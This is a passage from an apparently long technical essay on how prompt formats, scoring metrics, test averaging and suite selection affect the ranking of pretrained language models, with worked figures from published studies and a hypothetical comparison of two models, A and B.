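Prompt format is one of several evaluation choices, and Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo tested eight such choices together. They mainly used 26 models of 2 billion parameters that, much like A and B, differ only in their training text. Each model learned one language (Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish) from 100 billion tokens, taken either from one of four web collections or from machine-translated English text. They evaluated 11 checkpoints of each model on 80 tasks in the four languages. For multiple-choice questions alone, the options combine into 1,488 setups.

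Nobody knows the true ranking of the 26 models, so they judged the setups by three properties of the scores:

- **Monotonicity** measures how steadily scores rise during training, as in Madaan and colleagues' study.
- **Non-randomness** is the distance between the best final score and chance, divided by the standard deviation of a model's last five checkpoints.
- **Ranking consistency** is the agreement between the rankings of the models at neighboring checkpoints, in the later part of training.

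To compare two options, they took all pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option did better on a property. The win rate is the average of this frequency over the three properties. They then repeated the comparison on checkpoints of three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

| Choice | 2B models | Models of 7B to 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | five beat none, 70% | five still preferred |
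| Question format | cloze 76%, multiple-choice 20% | cloze 61%, multiple-choice 38% |
| Metric | probability of the right answer 93%, accuracy 6% | probability of the right answer 63%, accuracy 37% |
| Length adjustment | per character, 55% | per character still preferred |
| Prompt wordings | a single wording, 37% | a single wording, 35% |
| Average across tasks | over tasks 56%, over categories 44% | over tasks still preferred |
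| Rescaling before averaging | no consistent winner | no consistent winner |
| Written answers (Norwegian only) | random sampling 64% | not tested |

Comparing models zero-shot, by accuracy and with one prompt therefore means using the weaker option for all three choices. Prompts with five examples had the clearest advantage in monotonicity, where they did better 84% of the time.

The large win for answer probability needs careful interpretation, because this metric is the probability that the model gives the right answer, without any comparison with the wrong ones. Suppose that on the BoolQ question about the ice-hockey team, an earlier checkpoint gives "yes" 0.30 and "no" 0.24, and a later one gives them 0.45 and 0.36. The probability of the right answer, "no", has gone up by half, yet the model prefers the wrong answer exactly as strongly as before. Any model that gets better at predicting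 text will tend to rise on such a metric, and monotonicity rewards that rise. (With the adjustment per character, the metric is closely related to bits per byte.) In the Norwegian tasks, Qian and colleagues also tried the right answer's share of the probability of all the options. On their overall scale from 0 to 1, answer probability averages 0.77, the share 0.51 and accuracy 0.38, so at least part of the advantage seems to come from dropping the comparison with the wrong answers. Qian and colleagues grant that a setup can do well on all three properties and still measure something narrow.

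As expected, the larger models raised accuracy's win rate on monotonicity from 9% to 53%, and the multiple-choice format's win rate on ranking consistency from 33% to 71%. In Norwegian, the hybrid format came first. The quality of whole setups carried over only moderately from the 2B models to the larger ones, with rank correlations from 0.30 in Norwegian to 0.66 in Finnish. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three larger models, trained on 6 to 15 trillion tokens, and the researchers call it suggestive. Models A and B probably resemble the small models more, if their team gave them the modest training budgets usual in such experiments. The results depend on whether a model has learned the format yet, and Madaan and colleagues' 7B models had not.

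### Two setups that nearly reverse a ranking

Qian and colleagues ranked the six Norwegian models by their average score on the multiple-choice tasks under two setups. Both setups included five solved examples and used the best of several prompt wordings. The first used the cloze format and measured accuracy. The second used the multiple-choice format and measured answer probability, and it also differed in length adjustment, rescaling and averaging.

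Kendall's tau between the six models' rankings under the cloze and letter setups was −0.6. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 swapped order and 3 did not. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under the cloze setup and last under the letter setup. Two models trained on machine-translated text went from the bottom to the top, so a team choosing its training text would have made opposite decisions under the two setups.

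The example shows how much rankings can disagree, but two sensible setups would presumably agree better. The same study found the multiple-choice format to be the least informative for models of this size, so the letter setup's ranking may mostly reflect noise and letter preferences. When scored by answer probability, this format also rewards a model for expecting some letter after "Answer:". Because the setups differ in five choices, the example doesn't show which of them reversed the order. Still, published comparisons of small models do use the multiple-choice format with zero-shot prompts, without giving readers a second ranking to compare.

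Taking the best of several wordings has the same flaw as OLMES's taking the better of two formats. After only 2 billion tokens of training, when the models knew very little, the best wording already scored 3.0 points above the average wording. That is more than half of the apparent benefit at the end of training, which was 5.3 points.

### Wording, option order and evaluation code

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) drew ten plausible prompt formats at random for each task and measured the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 points, and on several tasks it exceeded 70. The spread remained with larger models, instruction tuning and more solved examples. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, and changing the format often reversed which of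 two models scored higher.

Alzahrani and colleagues ranked 11 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, some base and some tuned, on MMLU or parts of it to see which changes reorder them. Shuffling the options, replacing A to D with unusual symbols, and switching between scoring the letters and scoring the answer texts each changed the ranking considerably. Removing the subject name from the instructions, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed it.

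The paper reports the agreement between rankings as 0.564 after shuffling and above 0.9 after rewording. It defines its measure to run from 0 to 1, but the accuracies it lists give the same 0.564 as an ordinary Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1. If both figures are ordinary taus, shuffling swapped 12 of the 55 model pairs and rewording swapped at most 2. Chance probably accounts for some of the 12, because the shuffling test used only three subjects. The 11 models also ranged from 42% to 73% on the full test, which makes most pairs hard to swap. Even a mild format change could reverse the order of two models a point apart, like A and B on AGIEval.

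Swapping the order of the answer options can show that a score doesn't reflect an ability to answer the questions. Wei and colleagues asked each BoolQ question with the two options in both orders and counted it as solved only if the model was right both times. MPT 7B scored 62.1% by letter in the normal order but solved 0.6% of the questions. On nearly every question it had got right, it chose the same letter after the swap, and 62.1% is the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

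The choice of evaluation program can also change scores and rankings. In 2023, people noticed that the MMLU scores on Hugging Face's public leaderboard did not match those in the papers. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes testing the same models with three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's, and the one the leaderboard used, from the research group EleutherAI. According to Analytics India Magazine, LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% with EleutherAI's program, compared with a published 63.7% from the original code, and the order of the models changed too. A perfect copy of LLaMA 65B tested with EleutherAI's program would therefore have seemed to fall about 15 points short of the published score.

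The usual remedy since then has been to evaluate all the models with one program. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used one set of prompts and the same five examples per subject for every model except Claude. Gu and colleagues list inconsistencies among older scores. Published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B alone range from 43.2% to 53.7%. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are less than a point apart (59.4% and 60.2%) on one leaderboard that used the cloze format, but 11 points apart in Meta's own figures, which are based on answer letters.

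Even when one program scores every model, the type of GPU and the number of questions it processes at once can change how the model's arithmetic is rounded. This can flip an answer when two options are almost tied, as they often are for weak models.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

A simple way to sort these effects is to write a score as a sum:

score = strength of the model + ease of the format + fit between model and format + noise

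When two models get the same prompt, the format changes the gap between their scores only if it suits one model better than the other. A format that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the gap unchanged, but one that lowers B's score by one point and doesn't affect A's would erase B's lead on AGIEval.

Wei and colleagues' zero-shot BoolQ results contain both effects. They scored the same 7B models in several ways, in percent:

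| 7B model | Letter | Answer text | Answer text, adjusted per character | Letter, if it is the most probable of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | 62.1 | 74.3 | 67.9 | 57.2 |
| Falcon | 57.3 | 73.6 | 64.5 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA | 59.9 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 50.9 |
| Llama 2 | 63.2 | 77.7 | 64.9 | 24.7 |

Switching from answer letters to answer texts raises every model's score by 12 to 16 points. Most of this increase is common to all the models and doesn't affect their ranking. But the increases differ by up to four points, which is enough to change the order, as MPT leads LLaMA by 2.2 points with letters and trails it by 0.7 with texts.

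The rule in the third column divides the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length in characters. This arbitrarily favors "yes", which has three characters to the two in "no", because dividing a negative logarithm by a larger number brings it closer to zero. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" needs more than 0.45 to win. All four models lose points under this rule, and Llama 2 drops from first place to third. In the last column, where an answer counts only if its letter is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, Llama 2 is last by 20 points. That kind of failure is more likely with zero-shot prompts. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that adding solved examples hardly changed the accuracy of their tuned Olmo model but moved nearly all the probability onto the predicted letter.

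Small rewordings can also reverse the order of two models with close scores. Gu and colleagues tested five models with their standard prompt and three variants, which changed the punctuation and the "Answer" label, replaced three of the five solved examples, or did both. The average over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score, which supports their conclusion that the standard is stable for single scores, but not for small gaps between models. On ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B was 0.3 points ahead of Llama 2 7B with the standard prompt, then 1.2 behind, 0.5 ahead and 1.6 behind with the variants. On average it was 0.5 points behind, with a standard error of about 0.5 across the four prompts, before any allowance for the number of questions. Either model could be better, although a test with only one of these prompts would have put one of them ahead.

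### Reading A's and B's scores as results of one prompt

Like many published tables, the invented table does not state the prompt format. B gave more right answers with one prompt, but that does not show it would lead with another, because results from a single prompt cannot separate B's ability from how well the prompt suits it.

Scores of 23.4% and 24.4% on AGIEval are what one would expect from two models that have not learned to answer with letters. If so, the test can't show whether the models differ in knowledge. The cloze format might help less here than on MMLU. Wei and colleagues' four 7B models gained only a few points from it on AGIEval, probably because the exam questions are hard and many make little sense without their options.

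The BoolQ scores are more suspicious. Those older models do far better when the evaluator compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so 55% and 58% suggest a letter prompt, an odd scoring rule or very little training. MNLI scores depend on the words the evaluator chooses for the three labels, and a zero-shot prompt has no examples showing the model how to use them. B's 1.5-point lead might vanish with different words.

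The team could use little compute to check whether the prompt explains B's lead. It could first run the color-copying test to see whether each model can answer by letter at all. Then it could test both models in the cloze and multiple-choice formats, using four or five wordings of each, with and without solved examples, and report B's lead for every prompt instead of keeping only the best score. If B leads by about the same amount throughout, the prompt doesn't explain the gap. If the other model leads on some prompts, at least part of the original gap came from how well the prompt suited each model. Qian and colleagues needed about 11,000 GPU-hours to run 286 checkpoints through every setup, or fewer than 40 per checkpoint. One of Madaan and colleagues' 7B training runs took about 15,000.

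## What an average over unlike tasks hides

Pretraining papers usually combine their tests into one average and judge the recipes by it. In the invented table, B's average is 2.0 points above A's, and most readers would remember that number. An average can be more reliable than any of the scores in it, or less reliable, depending on which tests the team includes.

### The gap and the noise of an average

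Suppose two models take K tests. On test i, the gap between them is gᵢ points and the standard error of that gap is sᵢ. An equal-weight average adds up the scores and divides by K, so

average gap = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

The question-sampling errors of different tests are independent, so their variances add:

noise of the average gap = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_K²)/K

The ratio of gap to noise determines what the average can show, and the threshold for significance is 1.96, as for a single test.

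Averaging helps when many tests show small gaps in the same direction. Suppose a training choice adds half a point on each of 16 tests, and the noise on each is one point, independent across tests. The ratio of gap to noise on any single test is 0.5, too low to detect the gap reliably. The average gap is still half a point, but its noise falls to a quarter of a point, so the ratio rises to 2. With K such tests, the ratio grows as √K. The warm-up that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied likewise had a steadier effect on their ten-test average than on some of the individual tests.

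Suppose two models differ by 2 points on one good test, and the noise in that gap is 0.5 points, so the ratio of gap to noise is 4. A team then adds three near-chance tests on which the models don't differ, each with noise of 1.5 points. The average gap is 2/4, or 0.5 points, and its noise is √(0.5² + 3 × 1.5²)/4, or 0.66 points. The ratio falls to about 0.8, and the average would favor the wrong model about 22% of the time. Adding just one of these noisy tests would keep the ratio at 4 only if the gap on it were 4.3 points, more than twice the gap on the good test.

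If the team weights each test by 1/s² instead of equally, the ratio in this example recovers to about 3.5. But the good test then has 75% of the weight, so the average mostly reflects that one score.

Run-to-run noise is probably not independent across tests. A seed that strengthens a network's preference for the letter A affects every letter-scored test in the suite. If each test has noise s and the errors on different tests have a correlation of r, the noise of an average of K tests is s × √((1 + (K − 1)r)/K), which never falls below s√r. With r = 0.2, the 16 tests above would reach a ratio of 1 instead of 2.

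### Where B's two points come from

The four gaps between A and B have question-sampling errors of 1.2, 1.2, 0.7 and 2.1 points, so the error of the average gap is about 0.7 points. B's average lead of 2.0 points is 2.8 times that error. If the models were equally accurate, a lead at least that large in either direction would occur about 0.5% of the time. None of B's four individual leads remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, so the average looks like the strongest evidence for B in the table.

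BoolQ and MNLI account for 4.5 of the 8 points in the summed gap, and a shift in answer preference could produce the whole lead on each test. Without them, the average gap is 1.75 points, only slightly smaller, but its standard error is about 1.2, and equal models would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Most of the remaining noise comes from TruthfulQA, which has 5% of the questions in the four tests (817 of 16,448) but contributes 58% of the variance of the four-test average.

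The result also weakens if we keep all four tests but allow for different training runs. Replacing the 1.2 points of noise in the BoolQ gap with the 3.4 points of run-to-run noise estimated earlier raises the noise of the average to about 1.1. The ratio then falls to 1.9, just short of significance.

### Rescaling by the chance level

A plain average treats one point on BoolQ as equal to one point on AGIEval, although BoolQ has 50 points between chance and a perfect score and AGIEval has 77.5. Many suites therefore rescale each score before averaging:

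rescaled score = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

Guessing then scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, or 100 in percent. This score is k from the guessing model, so it depends on the same assumption of random guessing. *SMELT* (2026), a study of how looped mixture-of-experts networks scale, applies the formula to 22 tests and takes an unweighted mean.

The choice of baseline matters a lot for A and B. The table uses a baseline of 22.5% for both AGIEval and TruthfulQA, and all numbers are percentages.

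| Test | A, above chance | B, above chance | A, above constant answer | B, above constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval English | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| BoolQ | 10.0 | 16.0 | −19.0 | −11.1 |
| MNLI matched | 1.0 | 3.3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 6.7 | −4.5 | −0.8 |

When scores are measured from the chance level, B seems to have almost twice A's ability. This rescaling divides the BoolQ gap by 0.5, which doubles it, so BoolQ now accounts for 47% of B's lead, up from 37.5% in the plain average. Rescaling by chance gives extra weight to two-option tests, which provide the least information per question.

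With the constant-answer baseline, B still leads, and by slightly more (3.7 points), but both averages are negative. A trivial rule that always answered "yes" on BoolQ and "entailment" on MNLI, and guessed on the other two tests, would have an expected average of zero and would beat both A and B. The new baseline doesn't remove the effect of answer preferences from the gap between the two models.

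Some teams set negative values to zero. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) does this because some of its scores fell slightly below the random baseline. Clipping the last two columns this way gives A an average of 0.8 and B 1.9, which shrinks B's lead from 3.7 points to 1.2. BoolQ no longer affects the comparison, and the table no longer shows that anything was wrong with it. Clipping also raises the average score of models that guess, since their unlucky scores become zero while their lucky ones stay positive. On TruthfulQA, a pure guesser would average about 0.75 after clipping instead of 0.

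### Other ways to combine the scores

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model's score exceeds the mean of a group of models. It gives a point more weight on tests where models differ little, which is misleading near chance. If every model in the group guesses on AGIEval, luck gives their scores a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a lucky one-point lead equals about 1.25 standard deviations. On HellaSwag, real differences between the same models might produce a standard deviation of 4 points, so a real one-point lead would equal only 0.25. With only two models, the size of the gap doesn't affect the z-scores, because the higher scorer on each test always gets the same positive value and the other gets its negative.

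Dividing each gap by its standard error avoids that problem and gives precise tests more weight. For B, the four ratios are 0.8, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.2. Their sum divided by √4 is 3.3, a stronger result than the plain average gave. However, that strength comes mainly from BoolQ and MNLI, which have the two largest ratios and the least trustworthy evidence.

A category mean averages the scores within each group of similar tests and then averages the groups, so five reading tests together count no more than one mathematics test. But someone has to choose the groups, and a noisy test alone in its category gets that category's whole weight. If the team put TruthfulQA in one category and the other three tests in another, B's lead would be 2.2 points with an error of 1.1.

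Win counts ignore the size of a lead, so a tenth of a point counts as much as ten. They also need many tests to show a significant difference. B's four wins out of four are not significant, since it takes six out of six to bring the chance of a sweep between two equal models below 5%.

| Way of combining the four tests | B's lead | Lead divided by its error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 points | 2.8 |
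| Average weighted by number of questions | 1.8 points | 3.4 |
| Rescaled by chance | 3.2 points | 3.1 |
| Rescaled by constant answer | 3.7 points | 3.2 |
| Rescaled by constant answer, negatives set to zero | 1.2 points | about 1.5 |
| Two categories, TruthfulQA alone | 2.2 points | 1.9 |
| Plain average without BoolQ and MNLI | 1.75 points | 1.4 |
| Win count | 4 to 0 | (12.5% by chance) |

B leads in every row, but the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 3.4. A team that chose its method after seeing the scores could report either a clear win or little difference.

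With more than two models, we can also use rank-based methods. The mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. The Borda count gives points for each position and, if there are no ties, ranks the models in the same order. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to cheat on, by training on them, to put a given model at the top. On a leaderboard of 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the typical number was 13 under the arithmetic mean, 12 under the median and 22 under the mean win rate. One huge score can pull up a mean, but a win rate can't exceed 100% on any test, which also limits the effect of a single freak result.

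Ranks can also mislead when several models score within a point of each other, as they often do near chance, because a one-point fluke can move a model several places. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) mentions one remedy, which is to group scores into one-point buckets and give every model in a bucket the same rank. This helps only partly, because 23.4% and 24.4% fall into different buckets while 24.0% and 24.9% share one.

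A more basic problem is that the ranking of two models can depend on a third. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Arrow* with 15 language models ranked on a world-history test by accuracy, speed and length of answer. When they added an older Llama 2 model, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, though neither model's results had changed. The Llama model was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's rank on speed. They found such reversals on 44 of 57 subjects.

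Majority voting avoids that dependence but can rank models in a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The votes here came from three different kinds of measure, which conflict more than most accuracy tests do, but three accuracy tests can also produce a cycle.

### Different tasks, different winners

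Every method so far uses a fixed list of tests. Dehghani and colleagues varied the list by taking the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite, and averaging the scores of more than 55 models over every possible selection of four. The 70 selections produced six different winners, and the top three differed among almost 60 of them. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five individual tasks they list.

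Those models had trained on the tasks and date from 2021, but averages of base models behave similarly. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, pretrained small models for Portuguese and scored them with the chance-rescaled average. They sorted ten tests into an Easy Set, on which scores rise early in training, and a Hard Set of school and professional exams and similar tests, which takes far more training text. Four of the eight models they compared show the pattern:

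| Model | Score on Hard Set | Score on Easy Set | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 32.4 | 26.4 | 29.4 |
| Tucano2 (0.6B) | 1.0 | 40.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 21.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| GlorIA (1.3B) | −15.4 | 27.3 | 5.9 |

Tucano2 and Qwen2.5 are less than a point apart on the average, but Tucano2 scores more than twice as high as Qwen2.5 on the Easy Set and only at chance on the Hard Set. Qwen2.5 does about equally well on both, so it is the better choice for answering exam questions, even though its average is lower. Qwen3 ranks first overall but seventh of eight on the Easy Set. GlorIA ranks last overall because its below-chance exam scores are subtracted in the average. This large penalty may reflect its answer preferences more than its knowledge of Portuguese.

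*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, a 2022 BigScience study, warns that even a one-percent change in an average zero-shot score can hide a large difference on a single task. With 31 datasets, a one-point change in the average could come from a 31-point change on one dataset and none on the others.

The study itself is a good example. Its main suite averages 31 datasets, and a second suite averages 11, ten of which are also in the first but with different prompts. On the larger suite, networks that read text from left to right scored 44.2%, and encoder-decoder networks, which process the question and the answer in separate parts, scored 39.9%. Random guessing would score 32.9%. On the smaller suite, the scores were 42.4% and 41.7%, and random guessing would also score 41.7%. The study attributes much of the larger gap to LAMBADA,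 a test of guessing the last word of a passage, which is close to what the left-to-right networks do throughout pretraining. It also reports that its main findings held across wide sets of tasks.

A single test can also decide the order of strong models. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) reports that its base model, which has 209 billion parameters, averages 80.59 over 23 tests, just ahead of Ling-3.1-Flash at 80.24. Ling scored 70.8% on C3, a Chinese reading test, while the other seven models in the comparison scored between 97.0% and 98.3%. Without C3, Ling would lead by 0.8 points. Ling also scored 88.6% on a broad set of Chinese exams, so its low C3 score probably doesn't reflect poor reading. It may come from a mismatch with the prompt or the answer format, since the evaluation program extracts answers from generated text. Reporting average ranks alongside average accuracies doesn't settle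 such cases. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both, and still cautions that the order of the models depends heavily on which datasets the survey includes.

### How suite builders choose their tasks

DCLM, a project for comparing pretraining datasets, chose 22 of its 53 tests for its main average, DCLM Core, to give a steady signal even for small models. It rescales each score by a baseline. Core still includes BoolQ, with ten solved examples in the prompt, a 230-question LSAT part of AGIEval, and a 32-question test of following copying instructions. A model that gets half the questions right on that last test has a standard error of almost 9 points, which alone adds 0.4 points of noise to the 22-test average. HellaSwag, with 10,042 questions, adds about 0.03.

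*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports the average over the full suite, the average over a fixed set of 17 tasks, and the probability the models assign to the right answers. Because of an evaluation error, the OpenEuroLLM study covers only 18 of the 22 tasks, so its averages are not comparable with those from the full suite.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues grouped tests by how similarly they ranked models, using 23,000 scores from 70 open models. A clustering program merged the most similar tests step by step, and the team chose by hand where to stop. They then moved a few tests so that each cluster had one format. This gave six clusters: science and mathematics multiple choice, other multiple choice, written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. The team looks at each cluster's average separately because a change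 to the code data should show up in the code cluster. They also replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where possible, dropped BoolQ, and moved CruxEval, a test of predicting what a program does, out of its cluster's average because its noise would have swamped the other tests.

The clusters rank models differently. Among the twelve base models in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, the leader in non-science multiple choice is eighth in written answers. The method is limited because the 70 models are finished public releases. Tests that rank those models alike may not do so for weak experimental models, whose scores on several tests may be mostly noise. For its smallest experiments, the team therefore uses a separate suite of easy tests scored in bits per byte and picks the data mixture with the lowest predicted average. The choice of tests in that average therefore directly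 affects which text the model is trained on.

The InfiX team started from 44 evaluation units, meaning tests or parts of tests, and scored each on four properties:

- popularity, the number of 24 recent model reports that include it;
- stability, how much its score moves when answers flip between checkpoints near the end of training;
- confidence, which combines the agreement between two halves of the test with the share of model pairs that the test can separate;
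- redundancy, how closely it ranks models in the same order as other tests in its field.

*InfiX-V1* kept 23 tests. It selected first for popularity, so that its scores would be comparable with other reports, then removed near-duplicates and tests that were both rarely used and low in quality. It kept four popular tests despite their low quality, including ARC-Challenge, and advises against reading much into small differences on them.

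Selecting the suite carefully helped modestly. On a typical test in the selected suite, the confidence interval for the gap between two models excluded zero for 74.6% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for random suites of the same size and balance. A quarter of pairs remained indistinguishable, even though these were large models scoring far above chance.

The team also drew 5,000 random suites and compared their rankings with the ranking from all 44 units. Agreement ranged from 0.615 to 0.923 in the middle 90% of draws. If the measure is Kendall's tau, as its symbol suggests, these suites ordered between 4% and 19% of model pairs the opposite way. The suite of the most popular tests had lower agreement than the average random draw, at 0.667, because it included groups of near-identical tests, so the same ability was counted several times.

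Adding more questions does not solve this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a statistical model to results from nine tests of AI agents, concludes that a test with many observations can still be a poor guide to the ranking, because its reliability depends on how much the models differ on it compared with the variation among its tasks. When all the models take the same tasks, the difficulty they share cancels, but the tendency of particular models to do well on particular tasks or tests does not. More questions of the same kind can average out the differences tied to tasks, but only a wider range of tests can average out those tied to tests.

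## Whether small gaps hold up later or at larger scale

A team that prefers B to A usually plans to use the choice behind B in a longer or larger training run. Testing whether a small model's lead holds up there requires training the losing options at full size too, which almost nobody can afford. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI have done this at a modest scale.

### Decision accuracy and the DataDecide models

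Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, pretrained models on 25 text collections, including well-known web collections, more strictly filtered versions of them, and mixtures of two collections. For each collection, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size and roughly 100 tokens of text per parameter. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

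They then took every pair of collections and checked whether the small models put the pair in the same order as the 1B models did. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, and tossing a coin for each would get 50% right on average. Decision accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2, where tau is Kendall's tau.

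Magnusson and colleagues defined the true order by the 1B models' accuracy, averaged over three seeds. Averaging was necessary because the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some collections on most tests. On the average of ten tests, with solved examples and the cloze format, the 150M models ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly and took about 2% as much computation to train as the 1B models. They also tried eight variants of fitting curves through several small sizes and extrapolating to 1B, which did no better.

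That 80% covers all pairs, including those where one collection is much better than the other, so it is too optimistic for small gaps. If the scores of the 25 collections follow a normal distribution at both sizes, each overall decision accuracy implies a correlation between the small and large models' scores. From that correlation we can calculate how often a collection that leads by a given gap at the small size also leads at the large size. The table below gives the gap in standard deviations of the small models' scores across collections.

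| Decision accuracy over all pairs | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.7% | 52% | 58% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% | 83% | 97% |
| 88% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |

A suite that is right for 88% of all model pairs is still wrong for about a third of pairs in which the two models are close together.

The tests also differ greatly in how much computation they need to rank the collections. ARC-Easy ordered them well with about a hundred-thousandth of the target computation, while HellaSwag needed much more. BoolQ was no better than chance at every smaller model size and became informative only at unfinished checkpoints of the 1B models themselves.

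### Signal, noise and their ratio

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why some tests predict much better than others. They ran 465 models, with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The models include 225 from the DataDecide suite, 120 late checkpoints of the OLMo 2 family and 73 open base models from other developers.

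They measure signal as the gap between the highest and lowest test scores in a group of models trained with similar computation, divided by the group's mean score. They measure noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first number divided by the second. Madaan and colleagues' seed study instead used the mean score as the numerator, and so counted the chance level as signal.

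Signal and noise both affect how reliably a test ranks models. At one small scale, CommonsenseQA and MMLU spread the models almost equally, with signals of 0.056 and 0.054. But MMLU had less noise, 0.004 compared with 0.010, and ranked the models more reliably.

Heineman and colleagues checked whether noise between checkpoints can stand in for noise between training runs by training twenty more 1B models, ten that differed only in their starting parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Tests with large swings between late checkpoints also had large differences between models with different starting parameters (R² of 0.82) and different data orders (0.86). The same tests are therefore noisy in both senses, but the two kinds of noise may not be equally large. Neighboring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so they could well differ less than separate runs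 do. Training the twenty extra models took 23,000 GPU-hours, which testing late checkpoints avoids.

Neither signal nor noise alone correlated strongly with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it and so accounts for about 63% of its variation (R² = 0.626). An appendix gives an R² of 0.569 for the same measure. Heineman and colleagues compared 22 ways of measuring signal and kept the one that fit best. That would normally inflate the result, but the runner-up fit almost as well (0.566), so the choice made little difference.

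Noise also limits forecasts. In one study, researchers fitted curves to smaller models to predict a 13B model's scores, and the predictions tended to be worse on tests where the 13B model's own late checkpoints varied more (R² of 0.426).

### Results for BoolQ and AGIEval

The table shows how well 150M models predicted the order of the 1B models, first using accuracy, the usual score for these tests, and then using bits per byte. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 log-probability a model gives the correct answer text, divided by the text's length in bytes, and lower is better. The signal-to-noise ratios are for the 1B models.

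| Test | Ratio, accuracy | Decision accuracy, accuracy (%) | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 47.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |
| AGIEval | 2.5 | 58.7 | 19.5 | 88.0 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 49.7 | 3.6 | 75.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3 | 14.9 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0 | 35.9 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 77.0 | 31.5 | 83.7 |

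Choosing a text collection by the BoolQ accuracy of 150M models was slightly worse than choosing at random. AGIEval accuracy did a little better, at 58.7%, but that may be luck. If the small models' order were unrelated to the large models' order, decision accuracy over 25 collections would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so results from 36% to 64% would be unsurprising. With bits per byte, the 62.3% for BoolQ is still weak evidence, but the 88.0% for AGIEval is far outside that range.

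BoolQ also shows the limits of the ratio, since with bits per byte it has the highest ratio in the table but one of the lowest decision accuracies. The correct answer is always "yes" or "no", so the score depends heavily on how much probability a model gives those two words after "Answer:". That probability could be very steady within a run and differ a lot between collections, without the differences carrying over from one model size to another, though Heineman and colleagues don't investigate this.

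### The ratios at 7 billion parameters

Nobody has trained 7B models on 25 collections, so Heineman and colleagues could not measure decision accuracy at that size and calculated only the signal-to-noise ratio. They estimated the noise from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, and the signal from at least eight open base models trained with about the same computation. The ratio was 2.99 for BoolQ, 4.23 for AGIEval and 23.94 for HellaSwag.

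The signal in these numbers is the gap between the best and worst models in the group. For eight models with normally distributed scores, a typical pair differs by about 40% of that gap, and the noise in the difference between two models is √2 times the noise in one model's score. A typical gap between two of these models is therefore about 0.8 times its noise on BoolQ, 1.2 times on AGIEval and 6.7 times on HellaSwag.

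Even these figures are probably too optimistic for a comparison like that of A and B, for two reasons. First, all the study's prompts contained solved examples, which usually make a base model's answers more stable, while A and B were given none. Second, the study's open models came from different developers, who used different data, designs and training settings. A and B differ in a single choice, so the true gap between them is probably much smaller, which makes the ratio of gap to noise smaller if the noise is the same.

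The noise estimate is probably too low as well. On AGIEval it was 1.8% of the mean score, which would be 0.4 points for models scoring about 24%. Madaan and colleagues found a seed standard deviation of 0.77 points for near-chance 7B models.

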